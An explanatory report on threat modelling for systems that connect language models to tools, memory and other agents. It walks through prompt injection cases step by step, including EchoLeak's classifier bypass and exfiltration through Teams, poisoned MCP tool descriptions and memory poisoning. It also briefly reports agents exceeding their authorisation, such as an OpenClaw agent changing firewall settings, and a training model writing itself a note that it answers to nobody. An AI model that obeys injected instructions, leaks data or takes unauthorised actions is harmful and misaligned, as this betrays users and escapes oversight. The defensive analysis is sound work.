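# Threat modelling for systems that connect language models to tools, data and networks, and deciding which systems are critical

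## Threat models and the parts of an LLM-integrated system

A large language model (LLM) is a program that computes what text is likely to follow a given piece of text. Companies first offered LLMs mainly as chat services, where a person typed a question and read the answer. Many firms now link them to other software so that they can search company files, read email, run commands or place orders. An LLM-integrated system is software that links a model to data, tools, networks or other programs in this way. A system that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal is an agent.

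Threat modelling means working out what could go wrong with a system and what to do about it, preferably before anyone builds it. NIST, the US standards agency, classes it in the glossary entry *threat modeling* as a form of risk assessment that covers both the attack and the defence. Security engineers did this for ordinary software long before language models, and most of the method carries over, but not the old assumption that a program will treat the text it handles as mere data.

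### What a threat model contains

Tufts University's introduction to threat modelling organises the work around four questions from the security author Adam Shostack: what are we working on, what can go wrong, what are we going to do, and did we do a good job? Answering the first means listing the assets, the things of value that need protection. These include obvious ones such as money and passwords, as well as customers' trust, which is easier to forget. For systems that include a model, Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* adds the integrity of the instructions and background data that go into the model, and of the actions that come out. It also warns that teams tend to under-protect abstract assets such as trust and correctness.

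Harm to information or to a system usually means the loss of one of three properties, which NIST's *Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 199, Standards for Security Categorization* (2004) defines for US federal agencies. Confidentiality is lost when information reaches someone with no right to it. Integrity is lost when someone changes or destroys information without authorisation, and availability is lost when people cannot access the information or system they need. An assistant that handles a firm's email could compromise confidentiality by forwarding a contract to a competitor, integrity by altering the bank details on an invoice, and availability by deleting the mailbox.

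*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy for NIST, classifies attackers by what they want to violate, what access they have and what they know about how the model learns, according to the OECD's summary. Attacking an email assistant can require very little access, because anyone who knows the address can send it text. The inbox is therefore an entry point, a place where an attacker can put something in. The attack surface is made up of all the entry points and all the places where something can get out.

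A trust boundary is a line in a system where data or requests pass between parts that deserve different degrees of trust. Trust boundaries can lie between two programs on the same computer, as well as between the public internet and a private network. Tufts University advises that calls across a trust boundary often need authentication (confirming who is asking) and authorisation (confirming that they are allowed to), and that the receiving side may have to treat incoming data as untrusted and check or block it. Data flow diagrams and threat catalogues help engineers find these boundaries and what might cross them.

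On the same account, a well-written threat includes the actor, the preconditions, the action and the consequences. For example, a job applicant who knows that a firm uses a language model to score CVs hides an instruction in their CV for the model to approve it, and the firm interviews someone it would have rejected under its own criteria.

### The parts of the system

The model is at the centre of the system and by itself retains nothing between calls. Everything it works from has to be in the context window, the limited amount of text it can process at once. Part of that text is the system prompt, in which the developer sets out the assistant's role and limits. Ordinary code around the model, called the orchestrator, assembles the text, calls the model and acts on the output. When a conversation outgrows the window, the orchestrator has to cut or summarise something, and Wibowo and Polyzos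 (2026) point out in *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* that safety instructions at the very beginning can be lost.

Most systems also bring in outside text. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the software searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to the question and copies them into the context window. Memory works similarly, except that the system itself wrote the stored text, such as a user's preferences or notes on a half-finished task, in an earlier session. Because a bad entry can resurface weeks later, Wibowo and Polyzos want designers to treat every memory store as a trust boundary, controlling access to it and checking what is retrieved from it.

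Tools are functions that the model can call, such as querying a database, running a shell command or sending an email. Developers used to write a separate integration for each tool, but many now use a connector standard. The most prominent is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), whose software development kits are downloaded close to half a billion times a month, according to its July release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026). MCP calls the AI application the host, which opens a client for each server it uses. A server is a program, on the same machine or a remote one, that offers tools, data sources or prompt templates.

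The last part is other agents. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which cyber agencies from five countries co-wrote in 2026, notes that some agents can create sub-agents for particular sub-tasks. One model's output then becomes another's input.

### One request, there and back

Suppose someone asks an assistant whether they need a coat in San Francisco today. The Model Context Protocol (2026) documentation uses a weather lookup as a worked example, and the steps are roughly as follows.

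1. The application has already asked each server which tools it offers. The weather server replied with a tool name (weather_current), a description in plain language, and a specification of the inputs: a location and, optionally, the units. The application merges the replies from all its servers into one list for the model.
2. The application assembles the context: system prompt, tool descriptions, the conversation so far, anything from memory or retrieval, and the new question.
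3. The model produces output. This time it is a structured request to run weather_current with the location "San Francisco" and imperial units.
4. The application intercepts the request, and its client passes it to the weather server, which runs the function.
5. The server returns the result, here as plain text, and the application adds it to the conversation.
6. The model runs again over the longer text and produces an answer for the user. An agent may repeat steps 3 to 5 many times before it gets here.

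The model only emits a request to call the weather service. Ordinary code decides whether to carry it out, so a developer can add a check there that does not depend on the model. By step 6, the context contains text from different sources. The developer wrote the system prompt, the user wrote the question, and whoever runs the weather server wrote both the tool description and the result. The protocol specifies how these pieces travel but leaves the application to decide how to manage them once they arrive.

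### Instructions and data in one sequence

A model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and converts each into a list of numbers called an embedding. *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts* (2026) describes how the text is typically assembled, with developers writing a template with gaps and the software filling them with a user's message or a retrieved document. The result is a single run of tokens.

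*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) gives the formal version. Let $s$ be the developer's trusted instructions and $u$ the untrusted content. The model's input is one appended to the other, and its output is a probability distribution over a set of possible actions $\mathcal{A}$, which includes producing a token, calling a tool and writing to memory:

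$$x = s \,\|\, u, \qquad f\big(E(x_1), \dots, E(x_{|x|})\big) \in \Delta(\mathcal{A})$$

The embedding function $E$ gives a token the same embedding whether the developer or a stranger wrote it. An observer could label each position "trusted" or "untrusted", but that label is not an input to $f$.

The model does have some clues about which part of its input is which. Developers wrap each part in role tags, which mark it as "system", "user", "tool output" and so on, and train models to give the system prompt the most authority and tool output none. But the tags are themselves only part of the input, and following them is a learned habit. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested how well the habit holds inside the model. They trained classifiers on a model's internal activity while it processed identical passages in different tags, so the classifiers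 could learn only the effect of the tags. They then applied the classifiers to a conversation about gardening. The classifiers gave the model's own reasoning an average probability of 85% of being reasoning when the tags were in place, and 83% with every tag removed, so the result depended mostly on the style of the writing. Those two figures come from one conversation and one fairly small model, though Ye and colleagues report the same pattern in others.

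Older software had a similar problem, SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Parameterised queries solved it by guaranteeing that the database engine never interprets the contents of the form as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models have no equivalent, because "there is only ever 'next token'". *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) similarly describes today's markers and warnings as useful practice but not a hard security boundary, and lists stronger separation as an open research problem.

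### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of the developer's or the user's. It is direct when the attacker types it into the system, as when a customer tells a shop's chatbot to disregard its rules and list the staff discount codes. It is indirect when it arrives in content that the system takes in for another purpose, as with the hidden sentence in the CV. In the indirect case, the attacker needs no account, and the person using the system may have done nothing unusual.

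A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them. The term comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which tells a "nearly true story" about a company that sold computer time. The company's compiler had permission to write in its own directory so that it could record usage statistics. Users could name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote it, even though the user had no permission to write to that file.

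Hardy argued that the problem arose because the compiler ran "with authority stemming from two sources", its owner and its user, and had no way to specify which authority it was using for a given write. He proposed replacing file names with capabilities, unforgeable references that both identify a file and grant the right to write to it. Users could then give the compiler only the access they already had.

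An email assistant that follows instructions in a stranger's message and forwards its owner's contracts is also a confused deputy. David C worries that a repair like Hardy's will not fully work here, because a model cannot reliably distinguish the stranger's instructions from the owner's. He calls LLMs "inherently confusable". The damage can also be hard to notice. In a scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, an attacker takes over a minor tool that a purchasing agent uses, then alters contracts and approves payments through the agent. The audit logs look legitimate because a trusted agent carried out every action.

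### The baseline: a chat model on its own

A stand-alone chat model already has risks, and it is the baseline for seeing what connections add. It has a system prompt, a conversation and a reader, but no tools, retrieval, long-term memory or other agents.

The system's user may misuse it. The NIST taxonomy classifies this as a misuse violation, which Cisco explains as an attempt to get output that could harm other people. Misuse fits awkwardly under confidentiality, integrity and availability, because a third party can be harmed even when the model works as built and leaks nothing.

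Harm can also occur without an attacker, because language models produce plausible falsehoods, known as hallucinations. Microsoft lists the human errors that turn these into harm: people mistake the output for expert judgement, use it for purposes it wasn't designed for, or accept mistakes that the design makes hard to spot.

Training data can leak as well, because models memorise some of the text they learn from. The standard test gives a model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage from its training data and checks whether it continues with the other 50 word for word. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) describes earlier work that extracted entire copyrighted books, nearly verbatim, from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, and finds that extraction remains a risk in commercial services despite their safeguards. But a match doesn't always mean the model memorised the text. In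 a comparison in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026), capable models reproduced passages from outside their training data at essentially the same rate as passages from inside it, because they were copying text already in the prompt. An investigator who suspects a leak therefore needs a comparison with text the model cannot have memorised.

Finally, someone may have tampered with the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine its behaviour. Wibowo and Polyzos warn that a few examples in fine-tuning (further training on a small data set) can undo a model's safety training or plant a backdoor, a behaviour that stays hidden until a trigger appears in the input. A firm that downloads a model fine-tuned by a third party takes on this risk before it connects the model to anything.

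In the baseline, nearly all of this harm occurs only if a person reads the wrong answer and acts on it. Even an indirect injection, in a document that the user pastes into the chat, can do little more than corrupt the reply. If the same model has a payment tool, a hallucinated figure can become a transaction without anyone reading it first.

### Three disputed questions

Developers train models to rank instructions by source. If that training became dependable enough, designers could treat the model itself as a security boundary, relying on its refusals much as they rely on a password check, and could give agents far more useful work. David C thinks designers should not rely on the model this way, and should limit what the system can do when the model fails. Whether the training can become dependable depends largely on what the model learns from it. Ye and colleagues distinguish models that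 register where text really came from, which should resist attacks nobody has tried yet, from models that have only memorised the look of known attacks, which will fail against new ones.

A system can be judged critical by its impact, its access or its legal status. FIPS 199 uses impact, meaning how badly a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability would hurt the organisation or the people it deals with. A scheduling assistant seems minor by that measure, but it may seem critical when judged by what it can reach, since its login might open every mailbox in the firm. Laws can also designate particular systems or services as critical, regardless of their impact or access.

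Operators of factories and power stations divide their networks into zones, groups of systems with the same security needs, and allow only controlled connections between them. Defenders of the practice expect these connections to limit damage regardless of what is on the other side, because they can restrict which commands and data get through. But an agent whose job is to move information between zones has permission to use the connection, and it keeps that permission if it is hijacked.

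## What each connection adds to the attack surface

Even a sabotaged model can do little harm in a stand-alone chat unless a person acts on its output. Matsuoka (2026) points out in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* that malicious weights on a computer with no network access cannot send anything out.

Connecting the model to other software lets more people supply text that it reads, and lets its output take effect before anyone reads it. Each connection also brings the ordinary flaws of the software behind it. These are worth listing separately because engineers usually know how to fix them, whereas nobody has a complete fix for prompt injection.

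### One connection at a time

Imagine a letting agency whose staff use a chat model to draft letters. The agency first connects the model to its inbox and shared documents. Tenants, contractors and anyone else who knows its email address can now write text that the model will process. A roofer could hide an instruction in a quotation telling the assistant to describe the quotation as the best value, and the staff would get a slanted summary. The assistant can also leak data, even though it can't send email, if its interface has the ordinary flaw of displaying a program's output without checking it. Most assistants display formatted answers, and when an answer contains an image, the reader's browser requests it from whatever address the answer gives. If that address includes a tenant's bank details, whoever runs the server receives them.

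Web browsing exposes the assistant to text from anyone who can publish a page. It also gives attackers a way to get data out, because every request sends an address and the address can carry information. Anthropic tried to prevent this in its Claude chat app by letting the fetching tool open only addresses that the user had typed or a search had returned. Simon Willison, a software developer who logs prompt injection cases on his weblog, described in July 2026 how Ayush Paul got round the rule by using the tool's ability to follow links on pages it had already opened. Paul built a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet and told the assistant to find the user's profile by spelling out the name, so the requests to the site revealed it letter by letter. He got the user's name, home city and employer this way. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following such links. A fetching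 tool inside a company network also creates a risk of server-side request forgery, in which an outsider gets a server to request an address that the outsider can't reach directly.

Tools that read data, such as a search over tenant records, increase the amount of data an attacker could steal. They can also give attackers a way in, because outsiders wrote some of the text in those records. For example, what a tenant writes in a repair form goes into the agency's database. The usual flaw is a login with too much access. If the search tool uses an administrator's account, a hijacked assistant can look up every tenant in the building.

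Tools that can write data often add no entry point, but they make the existing ones more dangerous. By the start of June 2026, hackers had taken over high-profile Instagram accounts by asking Meta's AI support bot to link the accounts to a new email address. Willison hardly counts this as prompt injection. Meta had allowed the bot to skip through the account recovery process, and a web form with the same gap would have been just as easy to abuse.

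Code execution with network access gives the assistant nearly all the abilities of the machine it runs on. In March 2026 the security firm PromptArmor reported an attack on Cortex, an agent from the data company Snowflake. A user asked Cortex to review a code repository whose README file had hostile instructions at the bottom. Cortex could run certain commands without approval, including `cat`, which displays files. It ran a `cat` command that contained other commands, which downloaded and started the attacker's program. Snowflake has fixed this flaw, which is known as command injection.

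Some attacks on code execution don't depend on the model following hostile instructions. In August the researcher Johann Rehberger got Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to unpack an archive and run innocent-looking Python code. The archive contained a file with the same name as one of Python's standard modules, and Python loaded the attacker's file instead of the standard module.

With long-term memory, an attacker may need to reach the assistant only once. If the assistant saves a hostile instruction from an email as a note, it can read the note again after someone has deleted the email. Web software has a similar flaw, stored injection, where a site saves hostile text and serves it to later visitors. Memory also accumulates private data that is hard to delete. Many agents keep it in vector databases, and Wibowo and Polyzos note that these tend to only mark entries as deleted and need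 a resource-intensive extra step to remove them permanently.

A connector from another company exposes the model to text that company writes, because the model reads the connector's tool descriptions as well as its results. The company may also hold the logins that let the assistant into the agency's accounts. Both are supply-chain risks. *Taming OpenClaw* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of a popular open-source personal agent, cites an audit that found security vulnerabilities in about 26% of community-contributed agent tools. Most of these tools are presumably vulnerable through carelessness rather than malice, but an attacker can exploit either kind.

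Finally, connecting a system to other agents exposes it to malicious instructions that have hijacked those agents. Håkon Måløy demonstrated this kind of spread with Microsoft Word in July 2026. Hidden instructions in a source document make Copilot, Microsoft's assistant, alter the document a user is writing and copy the instructions into it, so the new document can spread them to others. Microsoft had 144 days' notice and, according to Willison, still has no mitigation that covers the whole class of attack. The usual flaw is that a system accepts messages from other agents without checking where the content came from.

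Whether such an infection dies out depends on the links between groups of agents as well as within them. Suppose that each hijacked email assistant hijacks on average $a$ other email assistants and $b$ coding agents, and each hijacked coding agent hijacks $d$ other coding agents and $c$ email assistants. If $a$ and $d$ are both below 1, neither group could sustain the infection alone. The two together can sustain it if

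$$bc > (1-a)(1-d)$$

With $a = d = 0.5$ and $b = c = 0.6$, the left side is 0.36 and the right side is 0.25, so the infection grows. Matsuoka gives a similar hypothetical case in which the overall growth factor is 1.092, and isolating agents from outside content and limiting what they store reduces it to 0.381. The numbers are invented, but a firm could test each group of agents separately, find that infections die out, and still be at risk once the groups exchange messages.

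| Connection | New entry point | New harm | Ordinary flaw it can bring |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (chat only) | What the user types or pastes | Someone acts on a bad answer | Few beyond those of any website |
| Documents and email | Anyone who can send a message or share a file | Slanted summaries; leaks through links and images in answers | Displaying unchecked output |
| Web browsing | Anyone who can publish a page | Data leaves inside the addresses requested | Server-side request forgery |
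| Tools that read | Text that outsiders typed into records | Theft of anything the tool's login can reach | Excessive permissions |
| Tools that write | Often none, but every existing one matters more | Altered records, payments, account takeovers | Missing authorisation checks |
| Code execution with network access | Downloaded packages, archives and repositories | Anything the machine's account can do | Command injection; loading the wrong file |
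| Long-term memory | Notes saved in earlier sessions | The attack outlives the text that started it | Stored injection |
| Third-party connectors | Tool descriptions and results from another firm | Redirected actions; theft of stored credentials | Supply-chain tampering; poorly protected tokens |
| Other agents | Their messages and the files they produce | Spread from one system to the next | Unchecked messages between services |

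### Why connections multiply risk

By now the letting agency's assistant takes in text from five sources that outsiders can write to: email, shared documents, web pages, calendar invitations and repair requests. It has four channels through which it can change or send something, because it can send email, edit tenant records, pay invoices and request web addresses. Text from any of the sources can end up in the same context window, and the model can respond to it by using any of the channels. With $r$ sources and $w$ channels, the number of paths from hostile text to harm is

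$$r \times w = 5 \times 4 = 20$$

The agency then adds a chat workspace that it shares with its contractors, where the assistant can both read and post. This raises the number of paths by ten, to $6 \times 5 = 30$. In general, an integration that allows both reading and posting adds $r + w + 1$ paths. Of the ten new paths here, four lead from the workspace to the old channels, five lead from the old sources to the workspace, and one begins and ends in the workspace.

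Counting paths is a crude measure. A path from a repair request to a payment is much worse than one from a calendar invitation to a typo in a record, and thirty paths don't make an attack thirty times as likely as one. Data theft also requires the assistant to have access to private data, which completes the combination that Willison calls the "lethal trifecta". But the count explains why people underestimate the risk when they approve integrations one at a time. Whoever approves the chat workspace will probably check who can post there, but may not consider that a contractor's message could trigger a payment.

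The count can also be too low, because systems share things that nobody thinks of as connections. Cline, which makes an open-source coding agent, used Claude Code to sort bug reports filed on its public GitHub page, and the prompt included each report's title. The security researcher Adnan Khan found that a title could get Claude Code to install a malicious package. The sorting job had no access to the keys for publishing new versions of Cline, but it shared a file cache with the nightly release job, which did. An attacker could therefore plant altered files in the cache and wait for the release job to load them. Cline was slow to act on Khan's report, and an anonymous attacker published an altered version of its software. That version only added a step that installed OpenClaw, but the attacker could have added something far more harmful.

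### From the first demonstrations to EchoLeak

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. They built test applications on OpenAI's models, with simulated search, email, an address book and memory, and also attacked the live Bing Chat. Bing Chat could read whatever page the user had open in Microsoft's browser, so the researchers hid instructions in the page's code, where a visitor wouldn't see them. In one test, the instructions were to find out the user's real name without raising suspicion. When the user asked about the weather, Bing Chat answered, then asked questions that the instructions had not specified. It asked about the user's plans for the next day, what kind of work they did and, on hearing "journalist", whether they wrote under a pen name.

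In the test applications, a hijacked email assistant read its user's address book and forwarded the hostile message to everyone in it, and another fetched new instructions from the attacker's server before answering each request. Bing Chat's filters stopped some prompts when a user typed them but missed the same kind of prompt on a web page. Attacks worked less well on GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as programmers type. Injection was possible, but it depended heavily on the surrounding code and was much less effective in larger programs.

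These were demonstrations, with mock data or the researchers' own pages. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a flaw that a researcher found in February 2024 in a widely used office product, Microsoft 365 Copilot. A phishing email made Copilot search the inbox for sensitive information and hide it in a link. The victim still had to click the link, and Microsoft fixed the flaw that July.

EchoLeak could be exploited without the user clicking anything. Researchers at the security firm Aim found it in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft. Microsoft deployed a fix in May, and the details became public in June. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) is the researchers' own account.

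1. The attacker sends an employee an email. Microsoft has a classifier that looks for prompt injections, but the email never mentions AI or Copilot and reads as if its instructions were for the employee. The classifier lets it through.
2. The email has to be among the texts that Copilot retrieves. It is therefore very long and repeats the same instructions under many headings, such as a guide to onboarding, a list of HR questions and a guide to leaves of absence. If the software splits long emails into chunks and retrieves those closest in meaning to the question, each heading gives the attacker another chance.
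3. The employee asks Copilot about one of those topics. Copilot retrieves a chunk of the email together with internal material. The instructions tell it to take the most sensitive information in its context and add it to the end of a web address that belongs to the attacker.
4. Copilot normally removes outside links from its answers. Markdown, the formatting language it uses, also allows a link whose text and address are in different places, and the filter doesn't recognise this form. At this point the attack works if the employee clicks.
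5. The attacker asks for an image instead of a link, because browsers load images automatically. But the page has a content security policy, a list of domains from which the browser may load images, and the attacker's domain isn't on it.
6. Microsoft Teams is on the list, and one Teams address will fetch any other address that someone gives it. The image therefore points to Teams, with the attacker's address inside. The browser contacts Teams, Teams contacts the attacker's server, and the secret arrives in the server's log.

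The email also told its "recipient" never to refer to it, for compliance reasons, so Copilot didn't cite it as a source. The employee would have seen only an answer, perhaps with a broken image.

Microsoft said that no customers were affected, so EchoLeak is evidence that the attack worked on a real product with its defences running, but not that any data was stolen. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, match each step to standard categories of software weakness, which helps show where the model's failure ends. The model treated an outsider's email as instructions, much as Hardy's compiler used its own authority to write where a user couldn't. Everything from step 4 onwards is a web security problem. A filter recognised only some ways of writing a link, and a trusted server would fetch anything (another case of server-side request forgery). An engineer could have found and fixed either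 flaw without knowing about prompt injection.

An allowlist does not stop data theft if an attacker can collect data through a permitted domain, and this weakness keeps turning up. In January 2026 Willison described an attack on the email assistant Superhuman, in which a hostile message got the assistant to send the contents of dozens of other emails to the attacker. Superhuman allowed images from Google's document domain, which also hosts Google Forms, and a form will save data that arrives in an image request. The same week, PromptArmor showed that Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent with a short list of permitted destinations, could upload a user's files to the attacker's account on Anthropic's own servers.

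### Poisoned tool descriptions

EchoLeak worked only if the employee asked about a topic that led the assistant to retrieve the attacker's text, whereas a hostile tool description is normally in the context from the start.

The security firm Invariant Labs demonstrated this in *MCP Security Notification*, published on 1 April 2025. It built a tool that adds two numbers and connected it to Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. The tool also took a third input, called "sidenote". In the tool's description, Invariant Labs told the model to read two files on the user's computer and put their contents in the sidenote, and warned that the tool wouldn't work otherwise. One file held the settings, and potentially the passwords, for the user's other connectors. The other was a private key for logging in to remote machines. Invariant Labs also told the model to chat about the mathematics of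 addition and not to mention the files, in case this upset the user.

Cursor's agent followed the instructions in the description. Cursor asked the user to approve the tool call, but the dialog showed a simplified summary that left out the key, so the user saw only an addition to approve.

In a second experiment, Invariant Labs also connected Cursor to a trustworthy email server. The adding tool's description now included a false notice that a technical problem required all emails to go to a particular address, from which the system would forward them. When the user asked the agent to email a named person, it sent the email to the attacker without ever calling the adding tool. An audit of which tools the agent had used would have shown only the trustworthy one, although the details of the call would have included the wrong address. So a threat model has to include every connector that is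 switched on, even if nobody uses it.

Checking a connector before installation gives limited protection, because its operator can change the description afterwards. Invariant Labs calls this a rug pull, and recommends that applications store a fingerprint of the approved description and reject a changed one. The firm's demonstration shows that whoever writes a tool's description can influence how the agent uses tools from other providers. It doesn't establish how common hostile servers are, because the firm, which sells security tools for agents, wrote both of the servers itself. Willison saw the findings as a case of the confused deputy.

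### Poisoned memory

Greshake and colleagues were also the first to demonstrate poisoned memory. They gave a test assistant a simple store for notes and exposed it to a hostile prompt, which made it save part of the prompt as a note. After they reset the assistant, it behaved normally until the user asked it to look up their last conversation. It then read the note and was hijacked again. The only effect was a pirate accent, but the note could have contained any other instruction.

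In 2026, Deng and colleagues planted a made-up policy rule in OpenClaw's memory, and in later sessions it cited the rule while refusing harmless requests. This is an attack on availability, but users could easily think the model was just over-cautious.

The delay between cause and effect makes these attacks harder to investigate, and memory makes them harder to clean up. Matsuoka describes a scenario where a firm deletes a hostile email but its instructions remain in the agents' memories. Some agents can only draft text, so they do no visible damage, but they can pass the instructions to an agent with access to the backups. He found no public record of a complete attack of this kind up to August 2026, though researchers have demonstrated its parts separately.

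There is also little evidence on how well defences work over such periods. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) reviewed 116 papers and found no benchmark that covers attacks that build up across sessions. A good score on the existing benchmarks is therefore weak evidence that a system with memory is secure.

Strange instructions may appear in stored text without an attacker. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that a model in training had summarised its work to free space in the context window. In the summary, the model added a paragraph telling itself that it was free of the roles that bind other chatbots and did not answer to corporations or governments. It then carried on with its programming task, and OpenAI saw no change in its behaviour. The company observed this extremely rarely, and in a different training run from the one that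 produced the released model. Still, a designer who checks only text from outside the system would have missed the added paragraph.

### Stolen credentials

Connectors need credentials, which attackers can steal without hijacking an assistant. The company Composio, for example, links agents to services such as GitHub and Gmail. Users approve each link through OAuth, a standard that gives a program a token to use in place of the user's password. Composio stores these tokens so that agents can work in the users' accounts.

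In May 2026 an attacker broke into Composio's systems. According to the company's incident bulletin (Composio, 2026), the attacker tried many combinations of exploits until one gave them a foothold in an internal agentic tool that monitored the company's systems and reported broken connectors. They used this tool to access the automated systems that repair connectors, then registered malicious tool definitions. Eventually they could run any code in the environment where Composio executes its tools.

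The attacker obtained the tokens for 5,001 GitHub connections and a few dozen others, about 0.3% of Composio's active connections. One of the GitHub tokens was Composio's own and gave access to its production code. The attacker had probably also reached a cache of 5,241 API keys, which customers' software uses to identify itself to Composio. In *The Composio Breach*, Kapoor (2026) adds the two figures to get 10,242 exposed credentials, but the API keys are only a possible loss. Kapoor also says the attack began with the theft of an employee's Gmail token. Composio confirms that the attacker used employees' Gmail tokens to get into some of its systems through emailed sign-in links, but doesn't say that this came first.

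The damage spread to companies that had built on Composio. Hyperagent's *Composio Security Incident* (2026) reports that the breach affected the GitHub tokens of a small number of its customers, although its own systems were untouched. Mintlify (2026), which makes documentation software, switched off the features that depended on Composio and revoked the credentials. Deleting a connection in Composio doesn't necessarily cancel the token at the connected service, and for some connections the end users had to cancel it themselves through GitHub, Google or another provider.

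None of the $r \times w$ paths describes this attack on Composio's customers. The attack would have worked even if their assistants had resisted every prompt injection, because anyone who holds a token can use it. A threat model therefore has to record where the credentials are kept, including those a supplier keeps.

A month before the Composio incident, the web hosting company Vercel disclosed a breach that began with a small AI tool from another firm, Context.ai. The Hacker News (2026) quotes Context.ai as saying that the intruder used a stolen OAuth token to get into Vercel's Google Workspace, even though Vercel was not a customer. Vercel's security team said the compromise of the tool might have affected hundreds of users across many organisations (Help Net Security, *Vercel breached via compromised third-party AI tool*, 2026). Arghire (2026) reports in *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS,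 Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks* that hackers have also been collecting AI access tokens, which let them run models on someone else's account.

### Mistakes without an attacker

If no outsider could write to any of the agency's sources, $r$ would be zero, and so would the number of paths, but the assistant could still pay the wrong invoice. The risk of accidents depends on the channels, $w$, and on how often the model makes mistakes, so a system closed to outsiders still needs a threat model. Wibowo and Polyzos expect hallucinations in connected systems to corrupt databases and cause failures that spread through services that rely on one another.

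Deng and colleagues give an example from OpenClaw that involved no attacker. A user asked for a basic security check of a machine. The agent inspected the machine, then changed the firewall settings and restarted services without authorisation. Each step made some sense given the one before, but together they caused a complete outage that left the machine inaccessible.

Checking each action separately may not catch this kind of failure. Chu makes the same point about attacks, which can do harm through a combination of individually permitted actions. Suppose the letting agency asks its assistant to tidy up duplicate records, and it merges the records of two tenants who are both called J. Patel. It then cancels what looks like a duplicate rent payment, notices a month later that the rent is short, and sends a notice of arrears. The assistant has permission to take each of these steps. In a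 chat, the same confusion would produce a wrong entry in a list of suspected duplicates, and someone who knew both tenants would probably cross it out.

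## Methods for threat modelling a particular deployment

To decide what to fix first, an analyst has to examine a particular deployment, with its own data, permissions and users, because a general list of what each connection adds applies equally to a law firm and a letting agency. Analysts usually start with the system's components, a catalogue of known attacks, or the outcomes that the owner could not accept. Thorough analysts end up using all three, but the starting point affects what they examine before time runs out.

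### Starting from the components

The component-led approach begins with a data flow diagram, which has four kinds of element: external entities (people and systems outside the owner's control), processes (running programs), data stores, and the data flows that join them. The analyst marks the trust boundaries on the diagram, then looks for threats to each element using STRIDE, an acronym for six kinds of threat.

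| Category | Meaning | Example at the letting agency |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Pretending to be someone or something else | A stranger emails the assistant in a tenant's name |
| Tampering | Changing data or code without authorisation | Hidden text in a quotation changes the assistant's summary |
| Repudiation | Denying an action when nobody can prove otherwise | A contractor denies sending the message that led to a payment |
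| Information disclosure | Revealing data to someone with no right to it | An image address carries a tenant's bank details to a stranger |
| Denial of service | Making a system unusable | Hundreds of long repair requests use up the month's budget for the model |
| Elevation of privilege | Gaining powers that nobody granted | A tenant who can only file repair requests gets an invoice paid |

Not every category applies to every element. In the usual version, an external entity is subject only to spoofing and repudiation. A data flow is subject to tampering, disclosure and denial of service, a data store to those three and repudiation, and a process to all six.

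AI Village, a community of hackers and researchers, published an early data flow diagram for LLM applications in 2023. A detailed example from 2025 is a medical assistant that Nagaraja and Bahsi model in *Cyber Threat Modeling of an LLM-Based Healthcare System*. A patient or doctor types a question into a web application. A planner and an executor then work with the model to answer it, using the patient's records, a translator and an outside medical knowledge base. The diagram has 5 external entities, 33 data flows, 7 processes and 4 data stores, with 8 trust boundaries. Under the rules above, the number of combinations to check is

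$$5 \times 2 + 33 \times 3 + 7 \times 6 + 4 \times 4 = 167$$

Many of the answers will be routine ("encrypt this connection"). The best argument for the method is that someone who goes through all 167 is unlikely to forget the routine ones, and ordinary flaws of this sort caused much of the damage in EchoLeak and the Snowflake attack. The method also works before anyone has written any code, and an analyst can notice that an unchecked flow crosses a boundary without having heard of a particular attack.

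The analyst also has to decide how to classify the model in the diagram. Nagaraja and Bahsi classed it as a process because they assumed that the hospital would run the model itself. They considered classing it as a data store, but this would have left out spoofing (for example, an attacker impersonating the planner to send the model hostile prompts) and elevation of privilege (for example, the model gaining access to patient data through badly configured permissions). If the hospital had used another company's model over the internet, they would have drawn it as an external entity, with spoofing and repudiation as the main threats. An analyst who draws the model this way will miss prompt injection unless they find it in the data flows.

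They found prompt injection in two places, the flow from the user to the web application and the model process. A security team could filter the flow, and a data science team could train the model to reject hostile prompts. In many organisations these teams work separately, so each could easily assume the other has dealt with the threat.

The method also suits language models poorly because analysts generally trust whatever is inside a boundary and concentrate on what crosses it. One boundary in the medical system surrounds the planner, the executor and the store where they keep intermediate results, including material from outside sources. A hostile sentence from the knowledge base would cross that boundary once and then count as trusted, although it is just as dangerous each time the model reads it. Wibowo and Polyzos therefore want a boundary around every memory store.

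Examining elements one at a time can also hide a confused deputy. When the letting agency's assistant pays a fraudulent invoice, the inbox and the payment tool have both worked correctly, and the fault lies in the path between them. The variant STRIDE-per-interaction examines pairs of connected elements instead, but Nagaraja and Bahsi preferred the simpler version because it ties each threat to one component.

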